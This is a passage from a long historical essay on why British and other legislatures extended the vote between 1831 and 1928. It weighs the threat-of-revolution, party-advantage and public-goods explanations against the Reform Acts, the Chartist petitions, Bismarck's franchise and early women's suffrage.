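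The method works only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the 1831 election solely through the riots. That is doubtful, since Sevenoaks is close to London and the same roads carried newspapers and travelling speakers. Allowing for the 1830 result removes the effect of lasting differences between places, but not of political news that arrived over the winter. An estimate several times larger than the simple one could mean that the simple one was too low, or that journey time also reflected influences other than the riots. The finding that riots pushed voters towards reform still seems solid, because the simple estimate does not depend on Sevenoaks, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

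A later study by the same two economists reaches a different conclusion. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck 2019) examines why members voted for or against the bill in March 1831, when it passed by one vote. For each member's area, it measures violent unrest, peaceful meetings and demonstrations, and petitions to the Commons about reform. It also estimates what each member personally stood to gain or lose, using the bill's lists of boroughs to be abolished and places to gain seats. Within each party, members from counties due to gain seats were more likely to vote yes. Urban violence had some effect, but less than petitions and public agitation, and rural violence had none. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed if any one of three influences (urban violence, agitation or self-interest) had been absent. With a majority of one, however,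 almost any influence that changed a few members' votes would have been decisive.

The two results can both be true. Most members did not live in the places they represented, and many spent much of the year in London, so burning ricks near a market town would have frightened its voters more than its member. The results also measure different things. Petitions are consistent with the theory that fear drove reform, because members could see from a petition signed by thousands, or an orderly meeting that filled a city square, how many people could turn out if reform were refused. Members at the time would not have separated peaceful agitation as persuasion from violence as threat so sharply. The vote in March 1831 also provides no evidence about the months when revolution seemed closest, between the Lords' rejection of the bill in October and the Days of May.

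Government bond yields give a rough measure of investors' alarm during the crisis, because lenders ask for a higher return when they fear that a government might fall and not repay its debts. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that British yields rose in the run-up to the Act and fell immediately after it passed. They take this as evidence that investors saw reform as relief from the threat of revolution. The yields do show that investors thought the danger was real and that the Act ended it. But a king without a working government is also bad for bonds, so yields alone are not enough to separate fear of revolution from fear of a prolonged deadlock.

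Aidt and Jensen's link between reforms and revolutions in neighbouring countries does not depend on the peculiarities of one country, and the French revolution of July 1830, months before Grey took office, fits it. They note that an earlier statistical link between strikes and suffrage reform, for twelve countries after 1880, disappears after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. Their own result holds up under those checks. It implies that alarm made reform more likely on average, but does not show whether it did so in Britain, or how.

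### Taming the Crown

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that the Whigs were more concerned with the king than with the mob. The monarch received a grant for life, the Civil List, and without answering to Parliament spent it on pensions, contracts and comfortable posts that kept ministers and MPs loyal. Peers who owned rotten boroughs controlled more than 200 seats. European liberals of the time thought the remedy was to give the vote to all those, and only those, who paid a certain amount in tax, because such men were too numerous and independent for a king or a peer to buy.

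On this account the Reform Act was one of a series of reforms. In 1831 the Whigs put the cost of civil government under Parliament's control. In 1832 they reduced the influence of the Crown and its allies over elections. In 1835 they extended the same approach to the towns, giving each an elected council that controlled its budget. The gentry had resisted professional police forces for more than a century because they feared that the king would use them as he pleased. Once elected bodies controlled spending, this objection lost its force, and the 1835 law required towns to set up police. In 81 boroughs that set up forces in 1836, policing took 23% of the next year's spending, which implies that their budgets grew by about 30%.

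Local landowners paid for much of the old volunteer policing themselves, so riots and other disorder were expensive for them. Cox and colleagues propose that this expense led enough landowners to support a reform that would let them share the cost with other taxpayers. In this account, elites gave some people the vote in order to repress others better, whereas in the threat-of-revolution theory they choose between concession and repression.

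The account explains the order of the laws well and also explains who got the vote, but it is weaker on what lawmakers intended. The creation of a police force in 1836 does not prove that anyone who voted for the bill in 1831 had one in mind, and Parliament had already created the London police in 1829, three years before the reform, by writing special safeguards into the law. Lizzeri and Persico similarly argue that the elite wanted elections to depend less on private favours, though they apply this view to the whole century of reform.

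### Who gained, and who did not

The Act itself is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the commitment theory. It raised the English electorate to somewhere between 620,000 and 800,000. The new voters were mainly shopkeepers, craftsmen with their own premises and better-off tenant farmers. The farm labourers who had rioted in 1830 still had no vote. Some poorer men lost the vote, because the Act disqualified borough voters who lived elsewhere and did not own enough property in the borough. The electorate shrank in a third of the boroughs that survived.

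In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote to only part of the people should not prevent a revolution. They say in a footnote that a partial extension has no value as a promise unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for reform by stages. This is reasonable, but the theory would then have to explain why the people left out did not revolt. The new Parliament did not use its taxes to help them. In 1834 it rewrote the laws on poor relief, a change that Aidt and Franck count among those that favoured the existing oligarchy.

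One radical explanation appeared in November 1831 in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a newspaper for working people whose pages Osborne reprints. The writer compared the government to a rich man who owes a sovereign to each of twenty creditors. Tired of their demands, he offers five sovereigns, and the creditors expect five shillings each. Instead he picks the five who need the money least but are the strongest and cleverest, pays them in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away from him.

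The story fits the events of 1831 and 1832 better than the formal model does. The middle-class reformers of the Birmingham Political Union had helped to organise the protests that brought Grey back to office, and the Act gave men like them what they wanted. The threat of revolution was most dangerous while shopkeepers and labourers acted together, and satisfying the shopkeepers was the smallest concession that could end it. The labourers and factory workers then had to seek the vote on their own, and by the end of the decade they were petitioning for it.

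## The Chartist petitions, 1838–1848

The working people who campaigned for the vote after the Reform Act of 1832 became known as Chartists. The name came from the People's Charter, a draft law published in May 1838 by the London Working Men's Association, a small club of skilled craftsmen. The Charter's six points were a vote for every man over twenty-one, a secret ballot, equal electoral districts, pay for members of Parliament, no property qualification for members, and a new Parliament every year.

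The last five points were meant to make the first effective. A secret ballot would protect a tenant from his landlord, and pay for members would let a man without private means sit in the Commons. To support equal districts, the Chartists' 1842 petition pointed to places like Guildford, which had 3,920 people and elected as many members as Tower Hamlets, which had 300,000. Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, gives the full text in *The People's Charter Petition*.

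Thomas Duncombe, the radical MP who presented the 1842 petition, reminded the House that a reform committee in Westminster had adopted the same six points in 1780 (Hansard, *The National Petition*). By 1842 many more working people supported them. Duncombe said there were about 600 Chartist associations in England and Scotland, and nearly 100,000 people gave them a penny a week.

### Why men organised after 1832

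Thomas Attwood, a Birmingham banker whose Political Union had campaigned for the 1832 Act, told the Commons in July 1839 how the movement began (Hansard, *The National Petition*). Birmingham had stopped agitating once the Act passed and waited through three sessions of the new Parliament. That Parliament first passed a law to coerce Ireland and the New Poor Law of 1834, which cut back relief outside the workhouse. Attwood took Birmingham's complaints to the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, who was unmoved and said that the men of Birmingham were not England. Attwood then went to Glasgow to find out whether people elsewhere agreed with him, and the national petition followed.

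Benjamin Disraeli, then a young Tory member, blamed the 1832 Reform Act for Chartism. He argued that the old voters had held power on condition that they ran the parishes, the courts and poor relief, while the new voters had power without those duties and wanted cheap government, which led to the New Poor Law. He thought economic distress alone produced "tumult" but seldom organisation.

*Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2025) finds that places in England and Wales that gained representation in 1832 sent Parliament more petitions afterwards, while places that lost it sent fewer. Aidt and Leon-Ablan conclude that reform and activism reinforced each other, which fits poorly with the Whigs' hope that a moderate bill would settle the question. But because the study compares places, the extra petitions could have come from either new voters or men who still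 had no vote. Attwood's account suggests that disappointment mattered at least as much as encouragement.

### Three petitions

There were six Chartist petitions, according to *Chartism's high tide* (2012) on the blog Chartist Ancestors, but the three national ones made the movement famous.

| Presented | Signatures | What the Commons voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1839 | 1,280,000 claimed | Considering the petition in committee | 46 | 235 |
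| May 1842 | 3,315,752 claimed | Hearing the petitioners' representatives | 49 | 287 |
| April 1848 | 5,706,000 claimed, 1,975,496 counted | A later motion to adopt the Charter | 15 or 17 | 222 |

The first petition did not ask for equal electoral districts. Attwood said its signatures came from 214 towns and villages and at least 500 public meetings (Hansard, 14 June 1839). Supporters had to unroll the second petition to get it through the doors of the House. About two-thirds of its names came from 371 places that supplied fewer than 10,000 each.

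These totals do not measure how many men wanted the vote. Duncombe acknowledged that many wives and several hundred young people had signed in 1842. Chase (2019), in *What Did Chartism Petition For?*, points out that Chartists canvassed for signatures instead of leaving the sheets out for people who already agreed. Canvassing made each signature easier to get, but it also brought the case for the Charter to a great many homes.

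The number of signatures claimed for the 1848 petition caused a scandal. Feargus O'Connor, the movement's best-known leader and by then member for Nottingham, put it at 5,706,000. According to the committee's report in Hansard's *The Chartist Petition*, thirteen clerks worked for more than seventeen hours and counted 1,975,496, and many consecutive sheets were in one handwriting. O'Connor replied that nobody could have counted so many in the time. His objection was plausible, because each clerk would have had to count about two and a half names a second without a break. They may have counted sheets and multiplied, in which case the official figure is an estimate. Even the official figure was about twice the number of people who could vote.

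For the last vote, UK Parliament's *1842 and 1848 Chartist petitions* gives 15 supporters and its *1848 Chartist Petition* gives 17. The higher figure may include the two tellers, the members who count the votes and appear separately in the official lists.

### Why the Commons refused

The 1842 petitioners put the electorate at a little over 900,000 in a population of 26 million. Attwood said that the voters of England were all middle class, so an MP who supported the Charter might alarm his voters while pleasing people who could not vote. Neither party expected to gain from supporting it.

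The motions in 1839 and 1842 were only for a hearing or an inquiry, and some MPs who disliked the Charter voted for them. Henry Warburton did so in 1839, although he opposed universal suffrage and annual Parliaments. Most MPs thought an inquiry would raise hopes that they did not intend to fulfil.

Lord John Russell, who had introduced the reform bill of 1831 and was now home secretary, answered Attwood mainly on economics. He said that no voting system could guarantee prosperity, and that the United States suffered slumps despite its wide suffrage. He warned that wages would fall if the change frightened employers and capital out of the country. He also pointed out an inconsistency in the petitioners' argument, since they said a million voters were too few to speak for the nation but claimed that a million signatories could.

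The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig member, gave the fullest argument against the petition in 1842, which Hansard's *Statement of the Delegate from Edinburgh* records. He supported the secret ballot, shorter Parliaments and an end to the property qualification for members, and said he was utterly hostile to only one of the six points. He argued that civilisation depends on secure property, so men without property, who would certainly attack it, should not hold supreme power. As evidence he cited the petition itself. Its signers objected to paying interest on a national debt of £800 million because men whom the people had not authorised had run it up, and they listed land and machinery among the "monopolies" they wanted to end. Macaulay took this to mean national bankruptcy and confiscation, followed by famine and then a military despot.

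His reading of the passage on debt was fair, but the passage on monopolies was vaguer than he allowed, and the petitioners also declared that they wanted "security of property". Much of his case assumed that poor men would vote as one body for the most extreme policy on offer. Russell's own speech gave a reason to doubt this. Attwood wanted more paper money, but Russell read out a manifesto in which O'Connor and other Chartist leaders called it a fraud on working people. Britain did not repudiate its debt when working men got the vote.

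### Newport, the strikes of 1842 and Kennington Common

In the July 1839 debate Attwood warned that no army in the world could put down the people of England if Parliament ignored them. That November several thousand miners and ironworkers marched on Newport in south Wales, led by John Frost, a draper and former mayor of the town who had signed the manifesto Russell quoted. About thirty soldiers in the Westgate Hotel opened fire, killed some twenty of the marchers and scattered the rest. Historians still disagree about whether Frost wanted to start a national rising or make a show of strength. A court sentenced Frost and two other leaders to death for treason, but the government transported them to Australia instead. Elsewhere the authorities jailed hundreds of leading Chartists, according to Past Tense's *Today in radical history* (2016), a radical history blog.

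Hunger led to the next confrontation. In April 1842 a correspondent in Burnley told Duncombe that people there rejoiced at news of a bad market in Manchester because it was "hastening the crisis". That August, strikes against wage cuts spread from the Staffordshire coalfield through Lancashire and Yorkshire, and strikers stopped the mills by pulling the plugs from their boilers. A meeting of trade delegates in Manchester resolved to stay on strike until the Charter became law. But many strikers cared mainly about wages, and Chartist leaders disagreed about whether to support the strike. Troops, arrests and hunger ended it within weeks.

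In February 1848 a revolution in Paris brought down the French king, and in March revolts broke out in Vienna and Berlin. The Chartists called a mass meeting for 10 April on Kennington Common in south London, from which they planned to carry their third petition to Parliament. The government, with Russell now prime minister, banned the procession and put the Duke of Wellington in charge of several thousand troops, whom he kept out of sight. It also swore in special constables, civilian volunteers with truncheons. Estimates of their number range from about 85,000 to 170,000. On 7 April the Commons debated the coming demonstration and then a bill for the "Security of the Crown" (Hansard, index to *Commons Sitting of 7 April 1848*). The bill soon became the Treason Felony Act, which made it easier to transport people for seditious speech.

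Estimates of the crowd range from 15,000 to more than 150,000. O'Connor agreed with the police that the procession would not cross the Thames, and the petition went to Westminster in cabs. The government made most of the arrests that summer, when it broke up what remained of the movement, including a group planning an uprising in London.

### What the Chartists lacked

In the spring of 1832 reformers urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England, and enough did so to worry the Bank. In 1839 the Chartist convention asked its supporters to do the same by emptying their savings accounts and exchanging paper money for gold. In the July debate Russell argued that the petition exaggerated workers' distress, because savings-bank deposits had exceeded withdrawals by more than a million pounds over the past year. Attwood answered that only £2 million of the £22 million in savings banks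 was in accounts of less than £20. His figure also showed that the people he spoke for had too little money to cause a run on the banks.

The loss of the middle class is therefore the best single explanation for the failure. Attwood had predicted that in a crisis shopkeepers and manufacturers would side with the workers. In the same debate Thomas Wakley, another radical member, told the people to stop petitioning a House that would never listen and to win over the middle classes first. By April 1848 large numbers of shopkeepers and clerks were serving as special constables against the Chartists. These shopkeepers and clerks already had the vote, and the revolution in Paris gave them reason to fear for their property.

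The split between "moral force" Chartists, who relied on argument and numbers, and "physical force" Chartists, who were ready to arm, damaged the movement. Attwood's promises of peace made the threat of force less credible, and the convention's advice that people arm themselves let Russell dismiss the petition. Historians often blame the split for Chartism's failure, but it cannot explain much by itself, because the reformers of 1831 also included both peaceful petitioners and rioters, and they won.

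Repression was easier than it had been before 1832. The 1842 petitioners complained of a new police force all over the country, an army kept to intimidate them, and 500 arrests. Some of those police worked for the town councils set up in 1835 and were paid for by middle-class ratepayers. Chase argues that after 1842 the state also learned how to manage the movement and its petitions.

Chartism also weakened as economic conditions improved. Trade recovered after 1842, and in 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that kept bread expensive. In 1839 Attwood had asked the House to at least repeal the Corn Laws, the New Poor Law and the currency laws if it would not widen the vote. Of these, Parliament repealed only the Corn Laws, and it left the franchise unchanged. Repeal also removed one of the main grievances that workers shared with their employers. Hardship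 does not explain everything, though, because a new slump in 1847 revived the movement without giving it any more influence over Parliament.

### Does 1848 count against the threat theory?

Britain did not extend the vote in 1848, although revolution had broken out in France and the government was alarmed enough to call in Wellington. The threat-of-revolution theory ought to predict reform in those conditions.

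Britain's failure to reform in 1848 is consistent with Aidt and Jensen's finding that a revolution abroad was associated with 75% higher odds of reform. If a country had a one in twenty chance of reform in an ordinary year, 75% higher odds would raise it to about one in twelve, and most countries would still not reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary of the research, adds that the link was stronger for countries geographically or linguistically close to the revolution. Belgium, which borders France and had a French-speaking elite, fits this pattern. Within weeks of the Paris revolution, its parliament cut the tax qualification for voting to the lowest level the constitution allowed, which nearly doubled the small electorate.

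Britain is a harder case for Acemoglu and Robinson's original model. Aidt and Jensen's version, which adds repression, can explain the lack of reform, since thirty soldiers had been enough to put down the rising at Newport and most of the middle class sided with the government. But it can also explain reform, by assuming that repression would have been harder. To test it, a researcher would have to estimate how hard repression would be before knowing the outcome.

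### Belgium, April 1893

Belgium kept its tax qualification for another 45 years. By the early 1890s about 137,000 men could vote in a country of six million. In April 1893, while revising the constitution, parliament voted down manhood suffrage. The Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike, and about 200,000 people stopped work. Troops and the civic guard killed more than a dozen demonstrators. Within a week of the strike's start, parliament gave every man aged 25 or over a vote, with one or two extra votes for men who had property, had an education, or had a family and paid tax. The party called off the strike, and the electorate grew about tenfold.

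The Belgian strikers had advantages that the English strikers of 1842 lacked. They struck for the vote from the first day, one party could start and end the strike, and they had allies among the Liberals in parliament. The extra votes made the concession easier to accept for the men who granted it, and a Catholic deputy, Albert Nyssens, had proposed them before the strike began. So the strike probably forced parliament to decide a question it had already opened, and ruled out a much narrower reform. In 1902 a larger general strike, for equal votes, failed.

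### Five points out of six

Parliament eventually enacted every point of the Charter except annual elections. It dropped the property qualification for members in 1858, introduced the secret ballot in 1872, made most districts roughly equal in 1885 and began to pay members in 1911. In 1918, eighty years after the Charter was published, it gave the vote to almost all men.

Chartism may have worked slowly, by keeping the demand alive and training people to organise. Aidt and Leon-Ablan's finding that activism and reform reinforced each other makes this plausible. But delays of 20 to 80 years leave room for many other causes, and the order in which the points became law suggests that Chartist pressure was not the main one. Macaulay spoke against the 1842 petition but said he supported several of its points, including the first two to become law. Universal suffrage, which he thought fatal to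 civilisation, was the last to pass. Disraeli, who voted against the first petition in 1839, carried the first large step towards universal suffrage in 1867.

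## Parties that enlarged the electorate to win elections, 1867–1885

In April 1866 Disraeli and most other Conservatives voted against a Liberal bill that, by Basu and colleagues' estimate, would have raised the share of men who could vote to 23.7%. In August 1867 Disraeli, now leading the Commons for a minority Conservative government, got an act passed that raised the share to 33%. Most of the new voters lived in towns, which mostly elected Liberals, and this complicates the party-advantage explanation that the Conservatives were outbidding their rivals for votes.

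### How Disraeli outbid the Liberals

Lord Palmerston, the Liberal prime minister, had kept reform off the agenda until he died in October 1865. Earl Russell, who as Lord John Russell had introduced the 1831 reform bill, succeeded him and proposed to lower the rental qualification in boroughs from £10 a year to £7. Dozens of Liberals thought this went too far. In June 1866 they joined the Conservatives to defeat the government on an amendment, and Russell resigned. The Earl of Derby formed a minority Conservative government.

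On 23 July 1866 the Reform League, which campaigned for manhood suffrage, marched to Hyde Park in London. The home secretary had closed the gates, and the crowd pulled down the railings. Disturbances went on for three days.

In March 1867 Disraeli introduced a bill to give the vote to every male householder in the boroughs, but its conditions would have excluded many of them. A man had to have lived there for two years and paid the local property taxes, called rates, in person. Better-off men would get a second vote. Three ministers had already resigned over the plan, including Viscount Cranborne, the future Marquess of Salisbury.

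The rule on paying rates mattered most. Many landlords paid their tenants' rates and added the cost to the rent, an arrangement called compounding. The bill excluded these tenants, perhaps 400,000 to 500,000 people. In April William Gladstone, now the Liberal leader, tried to include them, but some Liberals deserted him and he lost by 21 votes. On 17 May Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a Liberal backbencher, proposed abolishing compounding in the boroughs, so that every tenant would pay his own rates and qualify. Disraeli accepted the amendment without consulting the cabinet, telling a colleague that it would "destroy the present agitation and extinguish Gladstone and Co." By then he had dropped the second votes, and the residence requirement had been reduced to a year.

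The 1867 Act went further than the Liberal bill. According to Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, an unskilled labourer's household typically paid a little over £6 a year in rent, so the bill's £7 threshold would have left most of these men without a vote. Under the Act, the number of registered voters rose on average by 152% in the boroughs and 47% in the counties.

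### What Disraeli expected

The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb argued in 1966 that the Reform Act of 1867 followed from Disraeli's idea of the nation. In her account, he thought working men were loyal to the Crown and to established institutions, and would support a Conservative party that treated them as part of the nation. A year later, Maurice Cowling described the Act as the result of a contest for office among a few dozen politicians, in which Disraeli would accept almost any bill that kept the Liberals divided. Cowling's account fits the events of that spring better. Disraeli refused in April to enfranchise compounders, tenants who paid their rates through their landlords, when Gladstone proposed it, but agreed in May when Hodgkinson did. The first draft of the bill also contained many safeguards that Disraeli would not have needed if he had firmly believed working men were loyal.

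Llavador and Oxoby built a formal model of extending the vote for party advantage. As Lizzeri and Persico summarise it, a government needs a majority of voters to approve its taxes but can change who votes without their approval. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters support one party and 45 the other. If the smaller party holds office and admits 60 new voters, 40 of whom favour it and 20 its rival, it will win the next election by 85 votes to 75.

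This explanation is harder to apply to 1867 because the Conservatives' strength was in the counties. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a reform concentrated in the boroughs effectively ensured a Conservative defeat, and conclude that fear of unrest must have driven it. The Liberals did win the 1868 election by more than 100 seats. But Disraeli was risking less than one might infer from the number of new voters, because parties win seats one constituency at a time, and a borough that already elected two Liberals could not elect a third. The Act also kept a £12 occupation test in the counties, and the accompanying redistribution moved 25 seats to them from small boroughs.

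Fear of unrest may also have been a motive. On 6 May 1867 the Reform League met in Hyde Park again, in defiance of a government ban. The government had police and troops ready but let the meeting go ahead, and the home secretary resigned. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days after the meeting. In his remark to his colleague, he gave both ending the agitation and beating Gladstone as reasons.

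### Did the Act elect the Liberals?

Berlinski and Dewan tested whether the new voters caused the Liberal victory. They looked at boroughs whose boundaries and number of seats stayed the same between the elections of 1865 and 1868, and checked whether the Liberals gained more where the electorate grew more. They found no link between the growth of the electorate and the Liberal share of votes or seats, even after allowing for earlier trends and for errors in using registered voters to measure who was eligible. Reform did change the contests. Fewer seats went uncontested, more Liberals stood, and sitting members were less likely to run again in the places with the most new voters.

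This weakens the argument that Disraeli knowingly sacrificed his party to calm unrest. It does not prove that the new voters were evenly divided, because a comparison between boroughs would miss anything that moved all of them together, such as a Liberal campaign for working-class votes everywhere. The comparison also cannot show what Disraeli foresaw. The Conservatives lost in 1868 but, under the same franchise, won a clear majority in 1874, their first for over thirty years.

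In *Ballot or Bullet*, Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023) estimated that the average increase in voters under the Act cut the chance of disorder in a given month by more than 12 percentage points, about half the usual level. The fall came after the 1868 election, not when the Act passed. They searched more than 300,000 newspaper articles for reports of riots and disorder in 184 boroughs during 1868 and 1869. To predict how many men would gain the vote in each borough, they used the number of homes with rents just below the old £10 line, which had little to do with local politics. They also found that elections became more competitive, petitions to the Commons increased, and economic activity, measured from job advertisements, rose by about 15.5%.

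These results suggest that a politician who hoped to reduce unrest by extending the vote would have been right. But two years is a short period, and one of them included an election campaign. If the campaign was most heated in boroughs with many new voters, disorder there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Marcucci and colleagues built a longer series as a check, which reduces this worry. Elections remained dangerous. PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* counts 39 riots and 17 deaths in England and Wales at the 1868 election, and 61 riots and 13 deaths over the two elections that followed the introduction of the secret ballot in 1872.

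### The bargain of 1884

By 1884 a miner in a borough could vote, while a miner in a village outside it usually could not. Gladstone's second government proposed to extend the borough rules to the counties, where farm labourers would gain most. The Conservatives expected to lose county seats. They had a majority in the Lords, and Salisbury, their leader there, blocked the bill until the government produced a plan to redraw the constituencies.

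Liberals organised mass meetings against the Lords during the summer and autumn, and Queen Victoria pressed both sides to settle. In November Salisbury and Gladstone negotiated the new constituency map in private. The Lords passed the franchise bill, and in 1885 Parliament abolished most two-member constituencies. Salisbury wanted single-member seats because they would separate middle-class suburbs, which leaned Conservative, from the working-class districts that had outvoted them. Single-member seats also ended the Liberal habit of pairing a Whig landowner with a radical. Salisbury, who had resigned in 1867 to oppose a wider franchise, accepted one in 1884 in return for rules that would limit his party's losses.

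Both parties predicted the immediate effects in England fairly well. In the election of 1885 the Liberals won most of the English counties, and the Conservatives did unusually well in the English boroughs. Neither planned for the effects in Ireland. The new law roughly tripled the electorate there, and Charles Stewart Parnell's nationalists won 86 seats, enough to decide who governed. Gladstone then proposed a parliament for Ireland, his party split over it in 1886, and the Conservatives governed for most of the next twenty years.

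### Bismarck's miscalculation

Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, made a similar calculation on a larger scale. Since the early 1860s liberals had controlled the lower house of the Prussian parliament and refused to approve his army budget. Prussian law divided voters into three classes by the tax they paid and gave each class equal weight, which favoured prosperous townsmen, many of them liberals. Bismarck thought that peasants and labourers were loyal to the king and would outvote the liberals if their votes counted equally. Napoleon III had already shown in France that an authoritarian ruler could win elections under manhood suffrage.

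In April 1866 Bismarck proposed a German parliament elected by all men, and in 1867 he introduced this system for the North German Confederation, which became the German Empire in 1871. As a precaution, the constitution denied members any pay, which kept out most men who worked for a living. The liberals were still the largest party throughout the 1870s. They eventually lost ground, as Bismarck had expected, but he was wrong about who would gain it. The Catholic Centre party and the Social Democrats grew into mass movements that he tried and failed to suppress, and by 1912 the Social Democrats held more seats than any other party.

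His scheme depended on a belief about how the new voters would vote, and he had less evidence for that belief than Disraeli or Salisbury had for theirs. It did not require a threat from below or a party that the new voters already supported.

### Favours or sewers

Lizzeri and Persico offer a reason for extending the vote that applies whichever party the new voters support. In their account, a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with jobs, contracts and bribes, which leaves most existing voters worse off. A larger electorate makes buying votes too expensive, so politicians compete by promising things that benefit everyone.

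Their simplest example can be set in a town of 100 men, each with £1 that the council could tax. Sewers would cost all £100 and be worth £3 to each man. Only 50 of the men can vote, and two parties make their promises in turn.

1. The first party promises sewers. If it promised money, the second party could give nothing to a few voters and slightly more to all the rest.
2. The second party promises to tax all 100 men and pay just over £3 to each of 33 voters. They are two-thirds of the electorate, so it wins. The other 17 voters and the 50 men without votes lose their pound and get nothing.
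3. Now suppose all 100 men can vote. The same £100 still buys only 33 votes, which is no longer a majority, so the second party promises sewers too.
4. All 50 of the original voters now have something worth £3. For 33 of them that is about what they had before, and the other 17 are £3 better off.

An original voter who did not know whether he would be among the favoured 33 could expect about £2 under the narrow franchise and £3 under the wide one, so he would vote for reform. The example works only if sewers are worth between £2 and £4 to each man. If they were worth less than £2, the original voters would do better to tax everyone and share the money among themselves. If they were worth more than £4, the parties would promise sewers without any reform, because £100 would not be enough to buy a majority of even 50 voters.

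In the full model, the voters who respond most readily to favours lose from reform and oppose it, because parties court them under the existing system. The other voters become a majority for reform once public works are valuable enough, and Lizzeri and Persico argue that the growth of filthy industrial cities made them so. Between 1790 and 1890 the share of government spending that passed through local authorities rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Over the same century Parliament made voting for the bodies that ran poor relief less equal, giving large property owners up to six votes each. That is hard to explain if the elite simply feared the poor or had come to believe in their equality.

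The timing is less convincing evidence of a link between cholera and reform. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32 and 14,000 in 1866–67, and Parliament extended the vote both times. But the worst epidemic, which killed 62,000, struck in 1848–49, when Parliament would not consider extending it.

Town councils provide a better test, because they built the sewers and had their own electorates, which Parliament widened between 1869 and 1878. In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, Chapman followed 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending per head was highest where about half of men could vote, and beyond that point it fell by up to a quarter of the typical town's spending. Towns where the new laws brought in poor voters also increased taxes and spending more slowly than other towns. Chapman argues that families short of food would rather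 keep their money than pay for drains.

Extending the vote from the rich to the middle class raised spending, which fits Lizzeri and Persico's argument. The second half of the pattern contradicts them on working-class voters, whom Parliament admitted in 1867. An earlier study of similar data reached different results, which Chapman attributes to its smaller sample. He suggests that rich people may accept a mass electorate because the poor will help them keep taxes down, citing Disraeli's support for the 1867 Act as an example. That is possible, but how towns spent money after 1867 is poor evidence of what Disraeli was thinking beforehand.

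### Changed minds or new members

Disraeli's Conservatives were unlikely reformers, according to a study of Commons votes by Basu and colleagues. From the 1850s to 1884, the electorate that the typical Liberal member preferred grew from about 60% to 80% of men. The typical Conservative's preference hardly changed, and until 1906 at least three-quarters of Conservatives preferred a smaller electorate than the one their party had created in 1867. The study has little direct evidence on the 1867 bill, however, because the bill passed its main stages without a recorded vote. The two key votes that the study uses from that year both concern copyhold, a form of land tenure that mattered mainly in the counties.

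Members' constituencies also influenced their views. Members for places with very unequal earnings wanted a smaller electorate than members of the same party for fairly equal places, by 9 percentage points among Liberals and 13 among Conservatives. Earnings became more equal after the middle of the century, which may have made a wide franchise look less costly to existing voters. The earnings figures use average pay for each occupation, so they miss differences between men in the same trade.

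The method gives each member a single preference for his whole career, so these results cannot show members changing their minds. The average can shift only when new members replace old ones. Many educated people outside Parliament had not been persuaded by 1867. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, quotes the poet Coventry Patmore lamenting the start of "the orgies of the multitude".

The clearest Conservative conversions came fifty years later, in 1917. In the estimates, Conservatives appear to become more liberal from 1906 only when Basu and colleagues include the votes cast during the First World War. Of the English and Welsh Conservatives who had voted against manhood suffrage in 1909, 54.5% supported it in March 1917 and 83.3% in June.

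## Votes for women: lawful, militant and party politics, 1866–1928

In 1866 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a Liberal member of the Commons, presented a petition from about 1,500 women who wanted the vote for householders of either sex. In May 1867, during the debate on Disraeli's reform bill, he proposed replacing the word "man" in the bill with "person". The Commons rejected his amendment by 196 votes to 73. Women first won the vote in much smaller places.

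In December 1869 the legislature of Wyoming, a new American territory with about six men to every woman, gave women full voting rights. There had been no large campaign for this. The legislators seem to have wanted publicity and settlers, much like the frontier states that dropped property tests to attract migrants. Some of the Democrats who controlled the legislature may also have hoped to embarrass the Republican governor, who surprised them by signing the bill. In 1871 the legislature voted to repeal the law, but the governor vetoed the repeal and the legislature fell one vote short of overriding him.

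Utah's territorial legislature gave women the vote in 1870. Many outsiders expected Mormon women to vote against polygamy. They did not, and Congress took their votes away in 1887. Utah restored them when it became a state in 1896.

New Zealand followed in 1893, becoming the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. The Isle of Man had admitted some women to elections for its own parliament in 1881. Kate Sheppard and the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted women's votes partly to restrict alcohol, organised a petition that year with nearly 32,000 signatures, from almost a quarter of adult women of European descent. The lower house passed the bill. Richard Seddon, the Liberal premier, hoped the upper house would stop it and pressed one of his own party's councillors to change his vote. This so annoyed two opposition councillors that they switched sides,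 and the bill passed by 20 votes to 18. Women voted in the general election ten weeks later, which the Liberals won comfortably.

### Why a party would want women to vote

Teele argues that, where some men already had the vote, politicians gave it to women when they faced real competition and expected most women to support their party. Few women had ever voted, so politicians had little evidence of how women would vote. A broad suffrage movement helped by showing them which women were organised and what those women wanted, and it had branches and canvassers that a friendly party could use at the next election. On this account, a party that feels safe will not act, however large the movement is, and neither will a party in trouble that expects most women to vote for its rival.

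The theory can explain why some legislatures refused women the vote in one session and granted it in the next. In Québec, Teele's example, the Liberal party took up the cause in 1939 because it hoped to win with women's votes. The theory can also explain why reform came under governments of the left, centre and right. In the 32 countries where Teele could classify the head of government at the time of reform, the three were almost equally common. Chilean conservatives, for example, expected to gain votes from Catholic women.

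The theory that parties extended the vote when they expected to gain is hard to test, because politicians' expectations leave few records. If we infer that a party expected to gain because it extended the vote, no case can count against the theory. Teele also acknowledges a rival view of New Zealand, in which politicians guessed how women would vote from their beliefs about women's character and learned little from the suffrage movement.

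Many countries at first gave the vote to only some women. Norway, which had manhood suffrage from 1898, gave the vote to women with property in 1907 and to other women in 1913. Britain's 1918 Act set a higher voting age for women than for men. Teele argues that when conservative parties could not avoid reform, they agreed only to terms that would not put them at an extreme disadvantage, which often meant giving the vote to the women most likely to support them.

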